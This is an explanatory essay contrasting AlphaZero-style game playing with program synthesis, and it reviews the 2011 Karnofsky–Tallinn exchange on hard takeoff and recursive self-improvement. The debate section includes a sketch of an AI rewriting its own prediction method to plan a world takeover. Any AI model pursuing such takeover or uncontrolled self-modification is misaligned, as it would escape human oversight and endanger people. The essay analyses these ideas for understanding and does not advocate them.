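# AI systems that write AI programs, and how the task differs from playing a game

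## What a game player does and what a program writer does

A game-playing AI chooses moves in a game with fixed rules, such as chess or Go. A program-writing AI produces instructions that a computer will run later, perhaps millions of times, on data the AI never saw. In *program synthesis*, a computer automatically produces a program from a *specification*, a statement of what the program should do. Both kinds of AI search, but the game player looks for a good move among the legal ones, while the program writer looks for a working program among all the texts it could produce, which make up its *search space*. People have long disagreed about whether writing programs is a different kind of task from playing games or just a harder one. The disagreement matters most when the program is itself an AI, and it was part of a 2011 dispute between Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator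 GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype.

### AlphaZero, a game player

The London laboratory DeepMind built AlphaZero in 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how one algorithm learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, starting from random play and without human games to copy.

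AlphaZero has the exact rules of the game. It uses them to work out which position follows from a sequence of moves, to recognise the end of a game, and to score the result as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. The rules let it have a perfect simulator of the game, so when it tries out a line of play in memory, it reaches the same position it would reach on a real board.

Its judgement comes from a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The network takes a position and returns two things: *p*, a probability for each possible move, and *v*, a forecast of how the game will end. Before each move AlphaZero runs a tree search, which during training meant 800 simulated lines of play. The search favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, and that it has not yet visited much. How often it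 visited each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which tends to be better than *p* because the search has looked ahead. At the end of the game the rules supply the true result, *z*. Training then adjusts the weights, θ, to make this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows when the forecast was wrong. The second grows when the network's move probabilities differ from those from the search, and the third keeps the weights from becoming too large. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games, and the cycle repeats. This is *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and those that score well become more likely.

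For chess, the cycle ran for nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program of the time, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from better choices of which positions to examine. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program that was both general and strong, since earlier champions relied on knowledge specific to one game.

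In self-play, a player always faces an opponent of its own strength. Even among the first, random games, some end in a win for one side, so the player has wins and losses to learn from in the first hour of training.

### Three levels of program

A move only has to be good in the position on the board, but a program has to be right on inputs that nobody has tried. For example, in the Gregorian calendar a year divisible by 4 is a leap year, unless it is a century year not divisible by 400. A leap-year routine that checks only for divisibility by 4 is wrong for 1900 and 2100 but right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so someone who tested it on every year of their own life would find no error.

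The leap-year routine is a program that solves a task. So is AlphaZero after training, since it takes a position and returns a move. A program writer works one level up, producing programs that solve tasks. For example, it might take a description of the calendar rule and return the leap-year routine, which the user can immediately run and check against a calendar.

A program that writes learning systems is higher still. Suppose it had to write AlphaZero's training program. Reading the code would reveal little about how well the system would play, because the code contains no chess skill. The skill develops during training, which for chess took nine hours on 5,000 specialised chips that generated games and 64 more that adjusted the network. Comparing a thousand variants by training them one after another on that hardware would take about 375 days.

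Silver and colleagues met this problem when choosing how the network should represent chess moves. They tried a simpler scheme, one flat list of all possible moves, and had to train the network with it to learn that the final strength was almost identical and the training slightly slower. Even a trained player is hard to grade. In Go, the new system beat a previous version, AlphaGo Zero, by 60 games to 40. If the two were equally strong, the new system would still score at least that well about three times in a hundred, so chance could easily have hidden a smaller improvement in a 100-game match.

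Researchers in program synthesis used to avoid generating programs that implement machine-learning models because evaluating each candidate would take too much computation. *Type-driven Neural Programming by Example* (2020) makes this point in a footnote, while noting that such synthesis is possible in principle. Researchers left the task to a separate field, neural architecture search, which automates the choice of a network's layout.

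### The size of the search

There are a great many possible programs, but there are also a great many possible games, so the number of possibilities alone does not explain why programs are hard to write. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives the average number of possible moves in a position as about 35 for chess and 250 for Go. An expert game of Go lasts around 150 moves, so there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible move sequences.

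A token is a unit of program text, such as a name, a number or a symbol. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, there are 50^100, or about 10^170, possible texts of 100 tokens. This is smaller than the Go figure by a factor of 10^190. The number of possible texts reaches the Go figure at a length of about 212 tokens, which is still a short program.

Beyond that length, programs do have the larger search space. *Type-driven Neural Programming by Example* cites a figure of 10^5,943 candidates for a search to find an expert's version of MD5, a standard routine for turning a file into a short fingerprint. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the code, and *The Three Pillars of Machine Programming* (2018) reported that this made synthesis hard to extend past a dozen or so lines. Language models have since gone far past that limit, although the search space is as large as before.

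The size of a search space is a poor guide to how hard it is to search. Suppose a searcher must find a particular 100-token program, with 50 possible tokens at each position. If it learns after each attempt which tokens are correct, it can work out one position at a time and needs at most 50 × 100 = 5,000 attempts. If it learns only whether the whole program is right, it may have to try all of the roughly 10^170 programs in the same space.

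### Goals, checks and near misses

The rules of chess define the goal exactly, and a computer can quickly test for checkmate. A program's goal has to come from whoever wants the program, and people often leave out what seems obvious to them. For example, someone who wants a list sorted in ascending order might specify only that every item in the output must be at least as large as the one before. A program that discards the list and returns an empty one meets that condition, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. This is easy to fix for a sorting routine, but nobody has a definition as exact as checkmate for "a good chess-learning program", let alone "a helpful assistant".

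The procedure that scores a candidate is its *evaluator*. It may be a test suite, a proof checker, a timer or a human judge. AlphaZero's evaluator for a finished game is the rules of the game, which always give the correct result. A program's evaluator is usually a set of tests, which cover only a sample of the possible inputs. A routine that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, too many to test. The faulty leap-year routine passes any test suite that uses only years from 1901 to 2099.

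A program writer may also learn little from a failed attempt. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes DeepMind's system for programming contests, treats this as a central difficulty. It explains that the reward is very sparse, that changing a single character can completely alter a program's behaviour, and that it is hard to judge whether a partial or incorrect program is useful. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) makes the same point about a system that built short programs as if playing a game, where one wrong move could invalidate the whole algorithm.

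A program's score can be a misleading measure of how close it is to being correct. Changing one character in the correct leap-year routine, so that its final test for "equal" becomes a test for "not equal", reverses every answer. The routine then scores 0 out of 400 over a full 400-year cycle of the calendar. A routine that ignores its input and always answers "no" scores 303, because 303 of those years are not leap years. A search that followed the score would keep this useless routine and discard the one that needs only a one-character fix.

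A single move can lose a chess game too, but AlphaZero estimates the value of every position along the way, and its estimates improve with practice. Its training also adjusts weights, which are continuous. A small change to a weight changes the output slightly, so an error indicates which direction to adjust the weight. Program text can't be adjusted this way because it isn't continuous.

AlphaZero's training is program writing in a sense, since it produces a procedure that can handle positions nobody has seen. But the training fills in numbers inside a design that people had to write as text, with all the difficulties that involves.

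### What no checker can do

A better evaluator could not remove the difficulty entirely, because no general method can determine with certainty whether any given program is correct. Mathematicians have known this since before there were electronic computers.

Some programs stop, such as one that counts down from ten, and others run forever, such as one that counts upward without limit. The *halting problem* is to find a single method that correctly determines, for every program and every input, which of the two will happen. No such method exists, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936 and 1937. Suppose there were one, called H. A programmer could then write a program G that runs H on its own text and does the opposite of what H predicts. G would run forever if H predicted that it would stop, and stop if H predicted that it would run forever, so H would be wrong about G in both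 cases.

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to nearly everything else a program might do. *Rice's theorem* concerns any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No method can decide such a property correctly for all programs. We can use the leap-year routine again to show why. Suppose we have a perfect checker for correct leap-year programs and want to know whether some program A ever stops. We write a new program that runs A and then answers the leap-year question correctly. This new program is a correct leap-year program if A stops, but it never answers if A runs forever. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

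*Learning to Play* puts the number of chess positions at about 10^47. Because that number is finite, an unlimited computer could in principle work out the best move in every position, whereas no amount of computing power would make a general program checker possible. This is a real difference in kind, but I would not give it much weight because it seldom matters in practice. Working through 10^47 positions is also infeasible, and chess programs and programmers both manage without perfect answers.

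Both theorems concern a checker that must handle every program. They don't rule out checking particular programs. A program with no loops, and no routines that call themselves, always stops. To show that a program with a loop stops, it is enough to find a quantity that falls by at least one on each pass and can never drop below zero. Researchers have built tools that look for such quantities automatically and answer "stops", "does not stop" or "unknown", and have used them on Windows device drivers of moderate size. To avoid ever being wrong, such a tool must sometimes answer "unknown".

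A program writer has an easier task than a general program checker because it chooses what to write. It can keep to forms that are easy to analyse, or supply a proof with the program, and the customer can reject any program that comes without one. Checking a finished proof line by line is routine for a computer. However, the proof shows only that the program meets its specification. If the customer specified a leap year as any year divisible by 4, the program can be proved correct and still wrongly treat 2100 as a leap year.

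### Language models and coding agents

Most AI systems that write programs are now based on *language models*, which are neural networks that learn from a very large collection of writing, including program code, to predict the next token of a text. Further training teaches them to carry out tasks. When asked for a leap-year routine, a language model gives almost all its probability to texts that resemble programs people write, and almost none to the rest of the 10^170 possible texts. AlphaZero's network similarly helps its search by steering it towards a few promising moves.

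Reinforcement learning can improve the model further. The model writes many programs, an evaluator runs them against tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This works best when results are easy to check. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, Jason Wei notes that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to verify than to solve. He argues that this asymmetry has become one of the most important ideas in AI now that reinforcement learning works in general settings. However, training does not penalize errors that the evaluator misses. If the tests stop at 2099, training rewards the faulty leap-year routine as highly as the correct one.

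A *coding agent* is a language model that can read files, edit code, run it and act on the results over many steps. Its *scaffold* is the ordinary code that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory, which engineers can change without retraining the model. Working in steps makes a near miss far more useful. A blind search discards a program that scores 0 out of 400, but an agent can read the code beside the test results, notice that every answer is reversed, and change the one character responsible. This loop takes seconds for the leap-year routine, but with a training program like AlphaZero's, the agent may have to wait through hours of training for each result.

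## The 2011 dispute between Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn

In May 2011 Karnofsky phoned Tallinn about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small charity that worked on the dangers of future AI. Tallinn was a major donor, and Karnofsky was trying to judge whether SIAI's research would ever be useful. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. The argument continued by email until 24 June, and Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) then published the exchange.

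Tallinn was worried about a *hard takeoff*, in which AI overtakes people so quickly that they have no time to react. He put the chance of one this century at 10% or more. Karnofsky replied that SIAI's work would matter only if the takeoff happened through a computer rewriting its own source code. They spent much of the next six weeks debating whether that was likely.

### Good, Yudkowsky and Hanson

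The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for such a takeoff in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", in a passage that MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes. (SIAI later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.)

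The first step follows from the definition, since a machine that beats everyone at everything also beats them at designing machines. The explosion happens only if each better designer can also keep finding improvements of a useful size. The argument also starts after somebody has built an ultraintelligent machine. Good wrote that people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both to design that first one. Karnofsky took much the same view 46 years later.

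Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of SIAI, developed the argument in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He distinguished improving a result from improving whatever produces the results. An AI that writes a better chess program does not get better at writing programs. But if it invents a better way to store and retrieve memories than the one it uses, it can install the new method in itself and may then do all its later work better, including its work on the next method.

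In a series of blog posts debating Hanson (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008), Yudkowsky argued that people had never fully closed the loop of self-improvement. They invented farming, writing and science, and each invention made others easier, but their brains kept the same basic structure. An AI that could rewrite all of its own code would have no such fixed part.

Closing the loop does not guarantee an explosion. Yudkowsky's essay *Recursion Magic* takes the example of an optimizing compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor and makes the result run faster. A compiler is itself a program, so programmers can run it on its own code. Suppose this makes it 20% faster, and that a faster compiler finds proportionally more improvements on its next run. The total gain goes from 20% to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%. More generally, if the first gain is *g* and each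 gain leads to another *k* times as large, the total is

g + gk + gk² + … = g / (1 − k)

as long as *k* is less than 1. In the compiler example *g* and *k* are both 0.2, which gives 0.25. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Yudkowsky expected a weak AI to stall, as the self-modifying program Eurisko had done in the 1980s, and a strong enough one to race ahead.

Hanson objected that this was a new and untested theory, whereas his own forecasts used well-established social science. Yudkowsky had ranked new kinds of optimizer, such as natural selection or human brains with culture, first among the causes of faster progress, followed by changes to an optimizer, such as sex or writing, and then by ordinary inventions. Hanson found no theoretical argument for this order. He also questioned Yudkowsky's suggestion that a computer gives its user an advantage of only about 10%, even at making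 better computer tools. If ordinary tools already help people make better tools, AI might speed up an old process without starting a new one. Yudkowsky replied that the gain that mattered was the part that went back into making better tools, which he thought was small.

Neither of them measured *k*, for office computers or for AI. In 2011 Karnofsky asked how a program would determine whether a change to its code was an improvement, which it would have to do before any such loop could start.

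### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky did not think a powerful AI would need to rewrite itself. He pointed out that computers overtook people at arithmetic almost overnight by carrying out procedures that people already understood. The same might happen with prediction if researchers worked out how people turn information into predictions, because they could then program the method into a faster machine and give it more data. He compared the resulting AI to Google Maps. The user would give it a goal, and it would predict the outcome of each possible action and report the best one. The user would then decide whether to take that action.

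Tallinn asked whether it might be easier to start a program improving itself and wait. Karnofsky's answer, on 15 May, comes down to five premises:

1. When people fully understand the rules of an environment, they can simulate it, and a program can learn there quickly by trial and error. In theory, this could produce a superhuman chess player even if its makers had no deep understanding of how to win.
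2. Learning general intelligence in this way would seem to take a perfect simulation of the entire real world, which is not feasible.
3. A program that writes better AI programs needs a way to score the changes it might make to its code. To provide one, people would probably have to understand general intelligence and define it formally.
4. A computer that can write a generally intelligent program better than people can is probably already generally intelligent.
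5. Most useful superhuman programs, including the chess programs of the time, came from people working out the right algorithm. Few had taught themselves from the rules and a goal.

Karnofsky concluded that people would probably find the algorithm for general intelligence themselves, with help from computers. He could not see how a program less capable than a person could find it by editing its own code.

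### Tallinn's answer

Tallinn set out three scenarios for a powerful predictor. In the first, it cannot foresee the effects of changing its own code and hardware. He thought such a predictor would not really be more powerful than its makers, and there would be no takeoff. In the second, it foresees those effects better than its developers could and makes the changes, so it keeps growing more powerful. In the third, it can find improvements but not make them, perhaps because it has no drive to. Tallinn considered the third scenario unstable because anyone could write a simple "master" program that repeatedly queried the predictor for better code and installed the result.

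He thought a self-improving predictor was more likely than one that did not modify itself, because developers could build a superintelligent program more easily by using its early versions to make later ones. On 17 May he compared this to programmers using a compiler to compile itself. Machines have different strengths from people, so even an unfinished AI could be useful in its own development.

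Karnofsky agreed that developers would use such tools, but replied that this was people and computers working together, not a computer changing its own code until it became smarter than people. Tallinn's compiler example supports Karnofsky. A compiler that only recompiles itself soon stops improving, as Yudkowsky's arithmetic shows. Compilers have kept getting better because programmers write new versions.

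However, Tallinn's claim doesn't require the computer to work alone. If each version of an AI takes over a little more of the work of building the next, the work can pass gradually from people to machines, without a weak program ever having to manage by itself. Karnofsky's five premises don't rule this out, and he came close to describing it in June. He expected developers to ask an early AI how it could be improved and then consider the suggestions, or to build specialised programs that improved particular parts in a loop. Engineers now use coding agents in much the same way.

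A gradual handover would still make a sudden takeoff less likely, which was Karnofsky's larger point. In a passage quoted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection*, he later wrote that SIAI's theory depended heavily on a "discrete jump" that seemed unlikely to him.

The participants came closer to agreeing on the use of AI as a tool. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records a meeting between Karnofsky, Amodei, Yudkowsky, a colleague of Yudkowsky's and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Yudkowsky said he expected people and AIs to build advanced AI together. Steinhardt and Amodei answered that programmers already had help from compilers and from proof assistants, which help people write proofs that a computer can check. They still disagreed about whether an AI needed goals of its own to be much help with design. Yudkowsky thought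 that building a powerful AI would take decades longer without help from an AI that had its own goals.

The 2011 emails ended without agreement. Tallinn thought there was less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, that the first general AI would only make predictions, have no side effects and never help anyone build another kind of AI. Karnofsky thought they disagreed mainly about how to handle uncertainty and how people would use AI, and less about computer science. That may be true of their conclusions, but most of the five premises are about computer science, and there is now much more evidence about them than in 2011.

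### Learning without a simulator

Karnofsky's first premise is that trial and error works where people can simulate the environment. To rule it out for general intelligence, he must also assume that it fails where they can't, but neither claim is true in general.

A computer can simulate any program perfectly by running it, but a search that only checks whether a whole 100-token program is right may still need around 10^170 attempts. Besides simulation, the search needs a score, like the one AlphaZero got from self-play, that distinguishes promising candidates from hopeless ones.

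Language models learn without a simulator of the world. Their training text is a fixed record of parts of the world, and it does not change in response to a model's output. Nobody has built a perfect simulation of the real world, so Karnofsky was right that building one was infeasible, but he was wrong to think that a general system would need one. His own Google Maps design was also meant to work from fixed data, although he expected people to write its prediction method themselves.

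On the original call, Amodei had suggested that Google, Facebook or a similar company might change people's ideas about intelligent systems within a few years. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design that most language models use.

### The historical premise after AlphaZero

The track record of AI research up to 2011 favoured Karnofsky's fifth premise. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference had proposed self-improvement as a subject for AI research. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reported that attempts to build a system that could improve itself indefinitely had failed consistently for half a century, and that the idea had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy".

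Then AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone and beat the strongest conventional program. Chess had been Karnofsky's main historical example, so this weakens his fifth premise considerably. It also bears out his first premise, since he had said that someone could build a superhuman chess player this way under exactly the conditions AlphaZero had.

AlphaZero discovered how to play chess, but people still designed the system that did the learning: they wrote its learning algorithm and chose the layout of its network. A superhuman program whose learning algorithm was designed by another program would be stronger evidence against the historical premise.

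A record of past successes is weak support for a forecast. It shows which method has worked so far, and people may have designed most superhuman programs only because computers were too slow for training on AlphaZero's scale.

### Can a designer of AI be narrow?

In the fourth premise, Karnofsky argued that a machine better than people at designing AI would probably be generally intelligent. This is roughly the reverse of Good's argument that a machine better than people at everything would be better at designing AI. Good's claim is true by definition, while Karnofsky's is a guess about which abilities go together.

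The argument has some merit, because whoever designs an AI to do many kinds of work needs to know something about each, if only to tell whether the AI does them well. But Karnofsky himself suggested in June that someone might build a "philosopher AI", superhuman at philosophy but capable of nothing else. If superhuman philosophy can exist without other abilities, it is hard to see why superhuman AI design could not. The clearest counterexample would be a system that designs AI better than the leading researchers do but fails at intellectual work most educated people can do.

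Jonah Sinick made the related point in an online discussion that a general intelligence can construct algorithms in many different domains, while the impressive AI systems of the time could not. Sinick compared AI research to proving famous theorems one at a time. Proving one may help a little with the next, but a program that could prove all of them would be a very different achievement.

One participant replied that the methods were already more general than this suggested. A single algorithm gave the best known results on a class of problems where the aim is to break as few constraints as possible. An office-mate who had never taken a linguistics course was building a program to interpret the meaning of sentences. The participant agreed that few systems worked across several domains, but saw this as a symptom of other technical problems.

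In both examples, people used general methods but still had to decide how to apply them, so neither shows a machine constructing the algorithms itself. Sinick's description of AI systems is now out of date, since one language model can write programs for many fields. Whether it can also construct a better language model depends partly on how it would recognise one.

### How to score a better AI

The third premise combines two claims. The first, that a program needs some way to score changes to its code, is close to a logical truth, because a program with no information about which changes are better can only guess. The second, that people must understand and formally define general intelligence before they can provide the score, is an empirical claim, and there is good evidence against it.

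Karnofsky supplied some of this evidence himself when he wrote that human intelligence developed through trial and error over millions of years. Nobody had to define intelligence for this to happen, because survival and reproduction served as the measure of success. He objected that an AI could not repeat such a long process, so even a very intelligent one might not find a better method of prediction than the one humans use.

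Tallinn doubted that evolution had left so little to improve. He argued that human thought evolved recently and from unsuitable materials, while the body still had to do everything else it needed to. Evolution also selected for the survival of genes, which is not the same as selecting for good reasoning. Karnofsky accepted some of this. By 21 June he saw a substantial chance both that a general AI could improve its own prediction method and that it could not, at least not efficiently.

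Prediction is one of the easier abilities to score. Researchers can hide part of the data, have a program predict it, and compare the predictions with the hidden data. This requires no theory of intelligence, and it is how developers train language models to predict text. In the 2014 conversation, Yudkowsky made a similar point about beliefs, saying that "reality bites back" when they are wrong. He added that nothing comparable corrects a system with the wrong values.

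However, this kind of test covers only predictions whose outcomes somebody has recorded. Karnofsky's Google Maps design would have to compare many possible actions, and the user would take at most one of them, so the predictions about the others could never be checked against real outcomes. A forecast of what an action will do in 20 years also takes 20 years to check.

Tallinn suggested asking the system for improvements to its own code. If it could predict the outcome of any action, it could predict the outcome of a code change, which would give it the score Karnofsky said was missing. Karnofsky replied that a system might be able to cure every disease and still not know whether a change had made it better at prediction in every domain. This distinction is sensible because a cure works if patients recover, but a change to an AI can help with medicine and harm its judgement about something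 nobody thought to test.

One of Karnofsky's own sketches has this problem. On 26 May he described how someone might use self-modification to take over the world. The computer would alter its prediction method, work out a plan, and repeat until the plan was fast enough and its confidence in the plan was high enough. But that confidence comes from the altered method, so a change that made the system overconfident without making it more accurate could pass this test at once.

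Hal Finney, a professional programmer, had raised a similar problem in 2008 about Yudkowsky's example of an AI that improves its own memory. Finney asked what "better" would mean if a new method was better at storing memories but worse at retrieving them. Suppose the old method takes 2 milliseconds to store an item and 1 to retrieve it, and the new one takes 1 to store and 2 to retrieve. The new method cuts the total time from 210 milliseconds to 120 for a program that stores 100 items and retrieves 10, but raises it from 120 to 210 for a program that stores 10 and retrieves 100.

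Yudkowsky answered that a sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for and could weigh such gains and losses in a common unit. An AI without that insight would find it harder to rewrite itself, and human programmers would probably do most of the rewriting. This is a considerable concession to Karnofsky's position, because the AI must already understand its own parts quite well to improve them unaided.

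Karnofsky also thought that anyone who understood intelligence well enough to score it could go straight to building it. This doesn't follow, because checking can be much easier than solving, as it is with sudoku. A good test of intelligence might help a program search for better AI designs, even if its makers learned little from the test about how to build intelligence. People could then have a self-improving program before they knew how to write a generally intelligent one.

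AlphaZero's success does not remove the need for a score. The rules of chess determine who has won a game, but no such rules exist for deciding which of two AI systems is more intelligent.

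## Writing programs from exact specifications: theorem provers, Sketch and FlashFill

Researchers in program synthesis began with an easier scoring problem than the one Karnofsky raised. They defined success with a logical formula, and a program either satisfies it on every input or doesn't. Even so, their methods produced only small programs for about fifty years.

In the 1940s, "automatic programming" referred to assemblers, which translate abbreviated machine instructions into ones a processor can run, according to the computer scientist David Parnas, whom Loaiza, Wheeler and Birdwell (2019) quote in *A Partial Survey on AI Technologies Applicable to Automated Source Code Generation*. The phrase later referred to compilers. Assemblers and compilers both translate steps that a person has already worked out, whereas program synthesis starts from a statement of the result and has to find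 the steps.

### Church's problem

In 1957, at a summer institute on logic at Cornell University, the logician Alonzo Church asked for a general method that would take a mathematical statement of a circuit's requirements and either construct the circuit or show that none exists. The circuit receives a stream of bits and must output one bit after each input, before the next arrives. A circuit can easily meet the requirement "each output is the opposite of the latest input", but none can meet "each output equals the next input", because the next input has not arrived when the output is due.

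In 1969, Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber found a method for constructing circuits from requirements written in a particular logic. They treated the problem as an endless game in which the environment picks an input bit and the circuit picks an output bit each round. The circuit wins if the whole sequence meets the requirement. A correct circuit is therefore a strategy that wins whatever inputs the environment picks, whereas AlphaZero can play well and still lose some games.

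It is also impractically slow in the worst case. If the requirement has length n, the running time can grow faster than 2^n, 2^(2^n) or any taller tower of exponentials of fixed height.

### Programs from proofs

In 1969, Cordell Green, and separately Richard Waldinger and Richard Lee, used theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs, to write other programs. The user states the specification as a theorem that, for every input, there is an output with the required property. A proof that shows how to construct the output contains instructions for computing it. Waldinger and Zohar Manna later developed the idea into a general framework, published in 1980.

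Take the larger of two numbers, *x* and *y*. The theorem is that there is always a number *z* that is at least *x*, at least *y*, and equal to one of them. The proof splits into two cases. If x ≤ y, then *z* = *y* has all three properties. Otherwise *x* is larger, and *z* = *x* has them. Each case has its own answer, so the program must test which case it is in:

if x ≤ y, return y; otherwise return x

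A case split in the proof has become a conditional in the program. Loops and recursion come from induction, in which a proof for one number relies on the result for smaller ones. For example, suppose we want to divide a whole number *x* by a positive whole number *y*, giving a quotient *q* and a remainder *r* smaller than *y*. If *x* is less than *y*, the quotient is 0 and the remainder is *x*. Otherwise, x − y is a smaller number, so we may assume that we can already divide it by *y*. Adding 1 to that quotient and keeping the remainder gives the answer for *x*. In the program, "assume we can already divide x − y" becomes an instruction for the program to run itself on x − y:

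divide(x, y): if x < y, return (0, x); otherwise set (q, r) = divide(x − y, y) and return (q + 1, r)

To divide 17 by 5, the program goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2, then returns a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 2. It is correct by construction, and it always stops because induction requires the number to get smaller at each step.

However, this program is very slow for large numbers. Dividing 10^18 by 1 takes 10^18 subtractions, or about 32 years at a billion a second. A different induction, which assumes that we can already divide *x* by 2*y*, gives a much faster program. It doubles that quotient and, if the remainder is still *y* or more, subtracts *y* from the remainder and adds 1 to the quotient. This version needs only 60 doublings for the same division. Both programs meet the specification, which sets no limit on running time, so a prover that stops at the first proof may return the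 slow one. Parnas wrote that unless the specification already described an algorithm, the resulting program was typically "woefully inefficient".

The prover also has to find a proof. Manna and Waldinger's rules are complete for first-order logic, the standard logic of "for every" and "there is", so they can reach a proof of any theorem that follows from the axioms, but there is no limit on how long this takes. At each step many rules may apply to many lines, and every new line gives the rules more to work on. Induction is especially difficult because somebody has to choose what gets smaller, as the two division programs show. Manna and Waldinger worked through division, square roots and several sorting algorithms, but they chose the rules by hand. Loaiza and colleagues note that finding such a proof is generally much harder than writing the program.

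### Sketch and counterexamples

In Sketch (2006), by Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues, the programmer writes an outline of the program with holes in it, and the computer fills the holes. The outline leaves the computer far fewer programs to search, but it still has to find one that works on every input, and there are too many inputs to test them all.

Solar-Lezama's solution, *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, uses two components. A generator proposes a program that is correct on a short list of test inputs. A verifier then looks for any input on which that program fails. If it finds one, it adds this *counterexample* to the list, and the generator proposes another program. If it proves that none exists, the program is finished.

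Suppose the programmer wants the larger of two numbers and writes this outline:

if ☐ ≤ ☐, return ☐; otherwise return ☐

Each hole can hold *x*, *y*, 0 or 1, which gives 4^4 = 256 programs. One possible run goes like this:

| Round | Program proposed | Counterexample | Programs that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always return x | x = 0, y = 1 | 128 |
| 2 | always return y | x = 1, y = 0 | 64 |
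| 3 | always return 1 | x = 0, y = 0 | 12 |
| 4 | if x ≤ 0, return y; otherwise return x | x = 1, y = 2 | 5 |
| 5 | if x ≤ y, return y; otherwise return 1 | x = 2, y = 1 | 2 |
| 6 | if x ≤ y, return y; otherwise return x | none | 2 |

The two programs left at the end are both correct, since they make the same comparison in opposite directions. Five pairs of numbers were enough to eliminate all 254 wrong programs. Random pairs would have worked less well because, although the program in round 3 fails on almost any pair, the one in round 4 is correct on about three-quarters of pairs if positive and negative numbers are equally likely.

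The generator and the verifier can both use a solver, which looks for values that satisfy a set of logical constraints. The generator solves for values of the holes that work on a fixed set of inputs, and the verifier then keeps those values fixed and solves for an input that breaks the specification. Such a counterexample is much more informative than a bare "wrong", because it rules out every program that fails on it. Solvers can also reject many candidates at once without running each one.

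The original Sketch worked on programs with inputs of limited size and loops that ran a limited number of times, so its guarantee held only within those limits. The programmer also had to know the outline of the answer. Our outline already contains the most important idea, that the program should compare two things and return one of them.

### FlashFill

Few spreadsheet users would write a logical formula to tidy a column of names. In 2011 Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft Research published a method for generating programs from examples, which Microsoft built into Excel as Flash Fill. The user types the result they want for one row, and Excel generates a program to fill in the rest.

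Gulwani made the search manageable by designing a small language for transforming text. A typical program in this language joins several pieces, each either fixed text or a part of the input. It locates the input parts by patterns, such as "from the start of the last word to its end".

Suppose the input is "Ada Lovelace" and the user types "Lovelace, A." next to it. Many programs produce this output. The output has 12 characters, so there are 11 places where a program could start a new piece, and 2^11 = 2,048 ways to divide it. There may also be several ways to produce each piece. For example, the "A" could be a fixed letter, the first character of the input or the first capital letter.

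FlashFill stores all these programs without listing them. It marks the 13 positions before, between and after the characters, and draws an arrow from each position to every later one, which makes 78 arrows. On each arrow it stores all the expressions that produce the text between those two positions. Any route from the first position to the last, with one expression chosen from each arrow along it, is a program that gives the right output. If every arrow held ten expressions, the diagram would store 780 expressions and represent about 2.9 trillion programs. When the user supplies a second example, FlashFill builds a second diagram and keeps only the programs that appear in both.

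This works because FlashFill can check a piece of the output separately from the rest. Like someone searching for a program who learns which tokens are correct, it doesn't have to guess the whole program at once.

FlashFill still has to choose among the programs that fit the example. One of them ignores its input and prints "Lovelace, A." in every row, so Gulwani added a ranking that favours simple programs likely to work on other rows. But the ranking is a guess about what people usually want. Only the user can say whether "Grace Brewster Hopper" should become "Hopper, G." or "Brewster, G.", because "take the last word" and "take the second word" both fit the first example.

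### The cost of searching every program

Sketch and FlashFill both depend on people to narrow the search. *Universal search*, a method Leonid Levin published in 1973, works without that help on any problem whose answers a computer can check. It runs every possible program in turn, giving more time to shorter ones, and stops when one produces a correct answer.

It works in rounds. In round *k*, every program of length *l* bits, up to length *k*, gets 2^(k − l) steps. A 40-bit program gets one step in round 40, two in round 41, four in round 42, and so on. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share. If some program of length *l* solves the problem in time *t*, the search takes at most roughly

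2^l × t

Universal search is as fast as the best program for the job, apart from the constant factor 2^l, which depends on the program and stays the same however large the problem gets. This is an excellent result in theory, but the constant can be too large for practical use. For a 40-bit program that runs for one second, the search can take about 2^40 seconds, or some 35,000 years.

Forty bits is five characters of ordinary text. A million computers could cut the search to about 13 days, but another 20 bits would bring it back to 35,000 years. The leap-year rule in the programming language Python, `y%4==0 and (y%100!=0 or y%400==0)`, has 33 characters, or 264 bits. The factor for 264 bits is about 3 × 10^79. A language designed for calendar rules could express the rule in far fewer bits, but it could express little else. Gulwani did essentially the same thing for text.

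Shortly before language models took over the field, systems that wrote programs were still limited to short or simple ones. An article in Communications of the ACM describes PlinyCompute, which combined a neural network with a search to fill in details and could not write more than 50 or 60 lines. Microsoft's DeepCoder, from 2017, used a neural network trained to guess what a program would contain from examples of its inputs and outputs, and could solve only the simplest programming contest problems.

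### The labour of writing a specification

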